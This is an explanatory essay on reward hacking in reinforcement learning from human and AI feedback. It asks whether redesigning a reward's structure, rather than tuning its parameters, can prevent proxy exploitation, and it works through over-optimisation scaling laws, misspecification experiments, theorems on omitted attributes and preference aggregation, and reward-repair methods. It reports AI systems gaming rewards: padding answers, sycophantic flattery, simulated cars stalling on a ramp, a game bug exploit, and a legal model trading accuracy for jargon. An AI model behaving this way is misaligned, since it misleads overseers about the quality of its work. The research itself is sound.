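# Can redesigning the reward prevent reward hacking that preference tuning leaves in place?

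## What does preference training adjust, and what is reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system learns to earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to receive more of it. Chatbots commonly go through a version called preference training, in which the reward comes from human or AI judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers can improve those judgements, collect more of them and fit them more closely. Critics argue that some failures will persist despite these improvements until someone changes what the reward contains.

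Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic terms with a thermostat that reads the room temperature and can switch a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. It switches the heater on and off at random at first, but after many trials it settles on something like "on below 70, off above". This rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible responses.

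The thermostat's reward is close to what its owner wants, but nobody can write a reward formula that close for a chatbot. The true objective, meaning what the designers want, covers accuracy, usefulness and safety across requests they have not foreseen. No instrument measures all of that, so training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

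Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the proxy from human comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), described what became the standard recipe. The recipe starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating answers people wrote.

The first step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The contractors agreed with one another roughly 73 percent of the time, so the comparisons themselves are noisy.

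Next, the developers fit a reward model: a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between those numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers the first. The reward model's score for a response is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Fitting means choosing $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average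 of $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result.

In the last step the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. The quantity they maximise is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

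The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and responses $y$ from the current policy, $\pi_\phi$. This policy has its own adjustable numbers, $\phi$, and gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$. The starting policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The logarithm compares the two policies, and it is large when the current policy gives a response a much higher probability than the starting policy does. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this second term, the KL penalty, is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are most reliable.

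A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, though. Lambert derives the exact solution to the problem, a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward model overrates one response by $5\beta$, this policy makes that response about 150 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be.

Preference training adjusts $\theta$ and then $\phi$. Developers can adjust both again by repeating the cycle with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. They choose the rest of the design beforehand: the reward model reads only a prompt and a response, it returns one number, and training subtracts a KL penalty from that number.

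### What changes when an AI does the judging

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge with a language model. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two responses using a written principle. RLAIF is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Because an AI judge's mistakes are consistent, a policy can learn to exploit them.

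Replacing human feedback with AI feedback sacrifices little quality by ordinary measures. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), people preferred the outputs of the two methods at similar rates across three text-generation tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) compares two versions of RLAIF. In distilled RLAIF, the AI's comparisons train a reward model, and the remaining steps are the same as above. In direct RLAIF, the AI judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and training uses that score as the reward, so the Bradley-Terry step is unnecessary.

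Either way, the policy is still maximising a proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes RLAIF as having the same mathematical structure as RLHF but a different judge, so the reward inherits that judge's blind spots. *HRLAIF* (2024), which introduces a variant of RLAIF with answer checks for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, reports that during long training runs the reward kept rising while the model's benchmark performance fell. The paper attributes this to AI annotators being unable to check every detail of a response.

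### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective. Wang and colleagues write the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde r(x,y)$. They say hacking occurs when training systematically shifts probability towards responses that score well on $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ falls.

A gap between the two scores is not enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong and every ranking is right, so picking the response with the highest proxy score does no damage. What matters is whether the errors favour behaviour that training can find and amplify. (Whether any imperfect proxy is safe under unlimited optimisation is a formal question with a formal answer, for later.)

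Padding is the usual example. If longer answers tended to win in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to score length highly, and the policy will then write at length when a sentence would do. Flattery is another example. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it responded with admiration when a user claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert cites this case and notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive.

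Over-optimisation, a related term, means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings better results. An over-optimised policy scores higher with the reward model even on new prompts, but the reward model is a flawed measure of quality. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it saw and badly on new examples of the same task. Some reward hacking can also occur before over-optimisation begins, as when an answer gains both substance and padding and the substance still outweighs the padding.

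### The gold-standard experiment

Measuring over-optimisation directly is expensive because it takes fresh human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score throughout.

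They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. In both cases the proxy score climbed and the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

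$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the later damage. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, so halving $b$ doubles the distance a policy can move before it starts to get worse. For best-of-$n$, the researchers chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then successfully tested its predictions at $n = 60{,}000$.

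Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Increasing the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance; it only made training stop sooner along the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also calculated, but did not test, that retraining the reward model $k$ times during training would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. This would delay the damage but would not change the part of the shortfall reflected in $a$.

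A weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is not a person. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want, so it probably understates the problem. There is some evidence from human data. Lambert reproduces a 2022 result in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other.

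Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

Recent results on the effect of more data are discouraging. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score they could reach grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40 percent over that range. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fits almost equally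 well. Their tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so they do not cover full reinforcement learning.

This rise and fall does not always occur. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other patterns that theory allows, including steady improvement and immediate decline. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something close to immediate decline in a language model trained on legal reasoning by reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50 to 33 percent. That sample is small, but on a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right and corrected only 4 earlier errors. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

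### Structure, parameters and three claims

The adjustments so far (more comparisons, a bigger proxy, a different $\beta$) do not change the reward's design. The reward structure is the inputs a reward uses, the terms it contains, how it combines them, and whether these may change during training. The reward parameters are the adjustable numbers within a given structure. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *R* for rewards that a language model writes as code. Their system evolves the reward's structure and tunes its parameters as two separate problems.

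For the thermostat, narrowing the target band from two degrees to one changes a parameter, while giving it a reading from the electricity meter and subtracting the cost of electricity from its reward changes the structure. A wider band might save some electricity by accident, but two policies that produce the same temperatures at different costs would still earn the same reward, whatever the width of the band. The distinction is harder to draw with a neural reward model, because a large network that reads the whole response might learn the missing term from data.

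Critics often complain that preference training only adjusts a model, and some go much further. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), for instance, objects that RLHF changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal organisation unconstrained. The narrower argument about the reward is easier to test, provided one separates three claims that are often made together.

The weakest claim is that redesign is sometimes necessary. A single case in which no setting of the parameters serves the true objective would establish this, and such a case can be constructed by reasoning alone. The next-weakest claim is that redesign reduces reward hacking. Establishing this requires experiments that compare the old and new rewards after similar amounts of training, using a measure of quality that neither reward contains. It does not follow from the first claim, because a new term can fix one fault and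 introduce another.

The strongest claim is that redesigning the reward prevents reward hacking, meaning that no amount of training will raise the proxy reward while worsening performance on the true objective. One counterexample refutes this claim. A training run that shows no reward hacking is only weak evidence for it, because the gold scores in the experiment by Gao and colleagues also rose at first, then fell.

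## Which flaws in a reward can no choice of parameters correct?

A reward can fail at every setting of its weights, as in this invented example. A courier robot earns $w_1 \times$ deliveries $-\ w_2 \times$ minutes for each trip, and its owner can set $w_1$ and $w_2$ to anything. The owner also cares about safety, so the true value of a trip is the number of deliveries, minus 0.1 for each minute, minus 5 for each near miss with a pedestrian. The robot can take three routes.

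| Route | Deliveries | Minutes | Near misses | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 45 | 3 | −7.5 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The owner wants A. For A to outscore B, $10w_1 - 50w_2$ must exceed $12w_1 - 45w_2$, which requires $2w_1 + 5w_2 < 0$. For A to outscore C, $10w_1 - 50w_2$ must exceed $6w_1 - 60w_2$, which requires $2w_1 + 5w_2 > 0$. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions, even if the owner allows negative weights. On a graph of deliveries against minutes, A lies on the straight line between B and C, so its score is always two-thirds of B's plus one-third of C's and can't exceed both.

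A third term solves the problem. Suppose the owner sets $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.1$ and subtracts $p$ for each near miss. Route A still scores 5, and B now scores $7.5 - 3p$, so A scores highest once $p$ exceeds about 0.83. The owner doesn't need to know that the correct value of $p$ is 5. A low penalty leaves some of the ranking wrong, though. If $p$ is below 2.5, B still outscores C, so the robot will go back to B whenever roadworks close A.

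A more complex formula with the original two inputs could also pick out A, for instance by adding a bonus for exactly ten deliveries in fifty minutes. But it would fail if the robot could also drive route A recklessly, making the same deliveries in the same time but with three near misses. That trip is worth −10 to the owner. Every function of deliveries and minutes, including a neural network of any size, gives the safe and reckless trips the same score.

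### From the courier to a general argument

The critics' argument has the same shape:

1. Designers choose the reward's structure beforehand, and fitting adjusts only the numbers inside it.
2. For some objectives, no setting of those numbers ranks behaviour correctly.
3. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it will tend to find the behaviour that the reward overrates.
4. More or better data can only improve the choice of numbers, so in these cases someone has to change the structure.

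The premise about fitting mostly describes how the software works. For example, one of the simplified reward architectures in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) has only two tunable parameters, one for each type of message. The premise about training holds only if the policy can reach the overrated behaviour. If B did not exist, the courier's original reward would work with positive weights. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise and how many real rewards it describes.

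Wang and colleagues offer a very general version, which they call the proxy compression hypothesis. They suppose that the true objective depends on many features $z$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, so that $r^*(x,y) = f(z;x,y)$. The evaluator instead computes $e(x,y) = C(z;x,y)$, where $C$ is a compression that gives many different behaviours the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might score the same, as the safe and reckless versions of route A do. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever behaviour earns the score most easily. When developers repair the evaluator, the policy adapts to the repaired version, and the two may end up sharing blind spots.

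The hypothesis organises a lot of evidence, but it groups together faults that need different remedies. Wang and colleagues attribute compression to limited model capacity, pass-or-fail checking and restricted context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once). A larger reward model can ease the capacity problem without a redesign. Compression is harmful when it gives equal scores to behaviours of unequal worth or ranks them in the wrong order. Reducing many features to one number need not cause either error. The courier's true value is one number that combines deliveries, minutes and near misses without losing anything the owner cares about.

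Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and prove a theorem. In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if the dimensions had these weights:

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i \ \text{ if covered}, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)\,w_i \ \text{ if not}$$

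Here $w_i$ is the true worth of dimension $i$, $r_i$ is the reward for it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Since every $r_i$ is positive, dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover have the lowest weight relative to their worth, so the agent under-invests in them whatever values the designer picks for $r_i$.

No choice of parameters can fix this flaw, but it may be mild. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, only one is covered, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With $r_1 = w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 when the best split is 50 to 50, yet total quality is only about 5 percent below the maximum. The theorem guarantees a shortfall from the ideal, but it does not show that further training makes things worse.

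Wang and Huang also assume that any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the task must lose something important. A single score equal to the true value would lose nothing, but their formula excludes this case by giving uncovered dimensions no reward. Their result is therefore about rewards that omit parts of the task, and it applies to redesigned rewards too. Covering one more dimension helps with that dimension, but the agent still under-invests in those left out. This suggests that redesign can reduce hacking but not prevent it.

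*Alignment as Institutional Design* distinguishes structure from parameters within the AI system itself. It proposes a system of competing modules and argues that learning cannot determine how many modules there should be, just as nobody can discover the number of players in a game by playing it. Learning can partly determine the strengths of the connections between them. The argument relies on an analogy with economic institutions. The paper presents its design as a complement to RLHF, since someone must still decide which values to build in.

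The system by Li, Hao and colleagues searches over reward structures automatically, so the claim that structure cannot be learned is also too strong for rewards. Such a search needs an outside measure of which structure is better, and the courier's owner would have to count near misses to provide one.

### Wrong weights and wrong measures

Wrong weights are easy to correct because some choice of weights within the same structure gives the correct reward. The weights may not even need to be close to their true values. For the courier with a near-miss penalty, a penalty of 0.9 still selects the best route, although it is less than a fifth of the true figure.

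*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of reward error. A misweighted reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A scope error measures over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets. Correcting an ontological or scope error usually requires a new input or term.

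The researchers built nine faulty rewards in four simulators, covering road traffic, epidemic response, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing. They trained policies on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one, varying the number of parameters in the policy by two to four orders of magnitude. As the policies grew, the true reward fell for one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. In four of these five cases, the drop was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour.

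The traffic simulator gives the clearest example. Self-driving cars had to merge onto a busy highway, and the faulty reward was for high average speed, while the true objective was short commutes with little acceleration. Small policies merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Large policies stopped their own cars on the ramp, which let the highway traffic flow freely. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those stopped on the ramp.

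In the epidemic simulator, the faulty reward counted health and economic costs but left out political cost. Larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. But they did so before the public could see much sign of infection, and the true reward penalized the political cost of this. The omission is similar to the one in the courier's reward, which left out near misses.

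Some wrong measures were harmless. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the policy for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so the two rewards rose together. Some policies, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting. Wrong weights can be harmful. When a Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward did not drop as the policy grew, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

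The researchers invented all nine rewards, so the counts do not show how common these flaws are. They also did not search for other weights that might have fixed each reward, so the experiment shows that particular rewards failed, not that they would fail at every setting. It does show that ordinary checks can miss the problem, because in most cases the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated, even on the behaviour of the trained policies. Of the examples they examined, only the merging reward based on average speed had a negative correlation.

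### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

Omitting an attribute from a reward can do more damage than giving it the wrong weight, because the reward doesn't fall when an omitted attribute does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this damage has no limit. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a human's utility $U$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

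Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the robot could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Letting the attributes that the proxy omits fall to their minimum may not be a disaster. In one of their examples, a recommender system has four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being). Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has every attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system will push those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a utility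 of about 14. That is about 30 percent below the best state, but it could even be an improvement on a poor starting point.

The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For any utility level $u$, however low, and any omitted attribute, full optimisation leaves the human with utility no higher than $u$ if that attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, so neither new weights nor a more elaborate formula will help. The theorem requires that for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Without this condition the guarantee fails. In the paper's counterexample, the robot fully optimises a proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

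The model assumes that every attribute uses up some shared resource, so neglecting one always leaves more for the others. This would not hold for a courier whose careful driving also prevented delays, and leaving safety out of that courier's reward might do little harm. The assumption is more plausible for a system that has already made every improvement it can without a sacrifice, and can only improve one attribute further by giving up some of another.

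A complete list of attributes does not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that the earlier model ignores proxies that depend on every attribute but are simpler than human values, and shows that such proxies can also be catastrophic. In a simpler example, a controller sets two railway switches, and its values match human values in three of the four possible combinations. In the fourth, the trains crash. Humans value that outcome at 0 and the controller values it at 1, so an optimising controller causes the crash. This flaw is purely parametric, because changing a single number would correct it, so whether a flaw is structural does not determine how dangerous it is.

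Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to build a robot that preserves many attributes nobody has specified. The other is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first revision, so the safest instruction is to switch it off immediately.

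A series of incomplete proxies can keep raising utility if the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something on the proxy. The human builds each proxy from the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and replaces it before the robot has moved too far. Utility then rises until the most important attributes matter equally. If the robot also holds the omitted attributes constant, and each new proxy pairs the attributes that matter most and least, the process converges on the best possible state. Changing the terms during training is a structural redesign that provably works under these conditions, but it requires a human who can tell, at every stage, which attributes matter most.

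A designer who doesn't know which term is missing from a reward might try to learn it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to learn corrections to a hand-written reward, so the corrections depend on what information the preference data contains.

### When the form is wrong

A reward can include every relevant quantity and still combine them in a way that cannot express the task. Suppose the courier's owner wants it to keep to one side of the street for two blocks. Either side is fine, but crossing over is not. The reward adds one score for each block, $l_1$ for left or $r_1$ for right on the first block, and $l_2$ or $r_2$ on the second. The two acceptable trips earn $l_1 + l_2$ and $r_1 + r_2$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $l_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + l_2$. The acceptable trips' rewards add up to the same total as the unacceptable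 trips' rewards, so the unacceptable trips cannot both score below the acceptable ones.

The reward in this example is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. One such task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. Reinforcement learning usually has a discount factor, a parameter that makes later rewards count for less, but for some tasks no combination of reward and discount factor works.

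Such tasks also turn up when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition they tested, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made all the acceptable policies optimal and all the others worse. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the street example, where the two acceptable trips have nothing in common.

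They also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. Given a set of acceptable policies, it calculates how often each one visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from them by one action, and then solves a system of linear inequalities. A designer could in principle use it to check a reward's structure before training. However, it only works for a finite environment that the designer knows completely. Also, a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both.

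*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) disputes how much these counterexamples prove. One of them requires a reward to prefer one policy over another when the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. The policies produce identical behaviour, so it is hard to see why an objective should rank one above the other. The paper also cites later work by Abel and others that resolves one of the counterexamples with a simple change to the definition of a state. A similar change solves the street example, because a reward can penalize switching sides if the robot's state includes the side it used on the previous block.

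A reward without memory lacks an input, and how much this matters depends on which inputs it does have. A standard reward model for a chatbot takes the whole response as input, so it can penalise an answer that contradicts itself halfway through. But it sees only one prompt and one response, so it cannot penalise a chatbot for telling different users different things.

Other tasks are difficult for different reasons. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. An ordinary sum of rewards is also the wrong form if the owner wants an absolute limit on near misses, because enough deliveries will outweigh any fixed penalty.

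It can be hard to tell whether a reward has the wrong form or the wrong weights. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies rules that treat two reward signals symmetrically. In its experiments, the policy collapsed onto whichever signal was easier to satisfy, which was never correctness. When the assumed true reward was 90 percent the main signal and 10 percent the secondary one, performance on it rose and then fell. A designer can try to correct this by adjusting the weights if the rule allows unequal ones, but has to replace the rule if it is symmetric by construction.

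### One score for people who disagree

Preference training usually pools many people's judgements and fits one score to all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of this pooling when the judgements depend on "hidden context", which is anything the reward model does not receive as input. It might be the judge's identity, the criterion the judge had in mind, or a lapse of attention.

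Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 percent gain 20. Mentioning it therefore gives an average benefit of $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units. But in 80 percent of comparisons, users prefer the answer that leaves it out, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores that answer higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points. Collecting more comparisons from the same users only makes this estimate more precise.

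Now suppose the low-income students gain only 2 units each. The average becomes −0.4, and leaving the grant out is the better policy. Every user still makes the same choices, so the data are identical in the two cases, but the correct answers are opposite. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that no deterministic method that learns only from comparisons, even unlimited ones, can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

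Preference training ranks options by what voting theory calls the Borda count, not by average benefit. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a judge prefers it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can represent any function of its inputs, so a larger network would not correct the problem. The learned ranking can be wrong even when most judges prefer the option with the higher average benefit in every pair, so the problem isn't only that majorities outvote minorities. Because the Borda count is a voting rule, judges can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

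Even when people disagree, preference training ranks options by average benefit, under mild conditions, if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that average benefit is not always the right goal, since it can give great influence to a few people with extreme preferences.

A reward that gives each answer one score cannot distinguish an even split among users from general indifference. This matters because a split may mean that half the users strongly object. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a pooled reward cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. For a single pair of answers, this overstates the problem, because a unanimous preference produces a wide gap in scores while an even split produces none.

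Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread signals disagreement. They tested it on a public dataset in which some judges had been told to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the model's input didn't show which instruction applied. They then measured how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1 percent of prompts. Two versions of the new model did worse, at 30.5 and 32.1 percent, when the researchers ranked responses by their average scores.

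The improvement came from ranking each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution, so that a response some judges would strongly dislike scored badly. The rates then fell to 20.3 and 13.4 percent. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts was about 66 percent for both, against 68.2 for the standard model. The researchers did not train a chatbot against these reward models, so the figures don't show whether a policy could find new ways to score well. The new model can reveal that users disagree about the Pell Grant, but it learns from the same comparisons, so it still cannot determine whether the low-income students gain 2 units or 20.

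## Can preference data repair a reward that leaves something out?

The courier's reward failed because it depended only on deliveries and minutes. Suppose the owner replaces it with a neural network that scores each trip from a video, and trains that network on people's comparisons of trips. The video shows near misses, and people will choose the safe version of a route over the reckless one. Training will therefore change the network's weights until near misses lower the score, which adds the missing penalty to the reward without anyone writing it.

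This is a serious objection to the critics' argument. A large enough neural network can approximate almost any function of its inputs, so a reward model that reads a whole response usually has some parameter setting that would work. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is a faulty one with the same inputs, the difference $g = r - \hat r$ is also a function of those inputs, and a network that can represent $g$ can correct the fault. Writing the correction as a separate term may make it easier to learn, but one large network could represent the same reward.

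The argument still holds where the reward model has no access to the relevant information, such as what a chatbot told another user, or where its output cannot take the form the task needs, such as a record of how far users disagree. In the remaining cases, the data never included the behaviour that matters, so fitting does not push the weights towards the right penalty. The model can represent the correct reward in these cases, and training on better comparisons should be able to find it.

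### Learning the missing term from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill tested this kind of repair in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps a hand-written proxy and adds a learned correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state, and $g$ a neural network. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, then runs it alongside a reference policy, an existing policy that need not be very good. A judge compares the two policies' trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. PBRR then refits $g$ to all the comparisons collected so far.

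Fitting minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the total reward of each trajectory $\tau$. The second part keeps the total correction $g(\tau)$ close to zero on both trajectories of each pair in $D^+$, the set of pairs that the original proxy already ranks as the judge does. The third part applies to $D^-$, the set of pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly. Fitting could correct such a pair by raising the winner's reward or lowering the loser's, but the third part discourages any change to the reward of the winner, $\tau_w$, so fitting tends to lower the loser's. The researchers chose this because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that overrates something. They shrink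 $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as agreeing pairs accumulate, so the judge's preferences eventually dominate.

A one-step task shows why comparing against a reference policy can be efficient. A robot must choose one of $n$ doors. The proxy reward is highest for door 1 and second highest for door $n$, but door $n$ is actually the best and door 1 is poor. The reference policy always picks door 2, which is better than door 1. The policy trained on the proxy picks door 1, the judge prefers door 2, and fitting the reward to that preference lowers door 1's reward below door 2's. Door $n$ now has the highest reward, so a single comparison has solved the task. If pairs were chosen at random, it would take about $n/2$ comparisons on average for door 1 to come up.

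The method can also stall. If the proxy underrates the best door, the policy may settle on another that still beats the reference policy's choice. Every later comparison then agrees with the proxy, so the proxy isn't corrected further. A theorem in the paper guarantees only that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. It may still be far from the best. Unlike the experiments, the theorem also assumes that judges never make mistakes.

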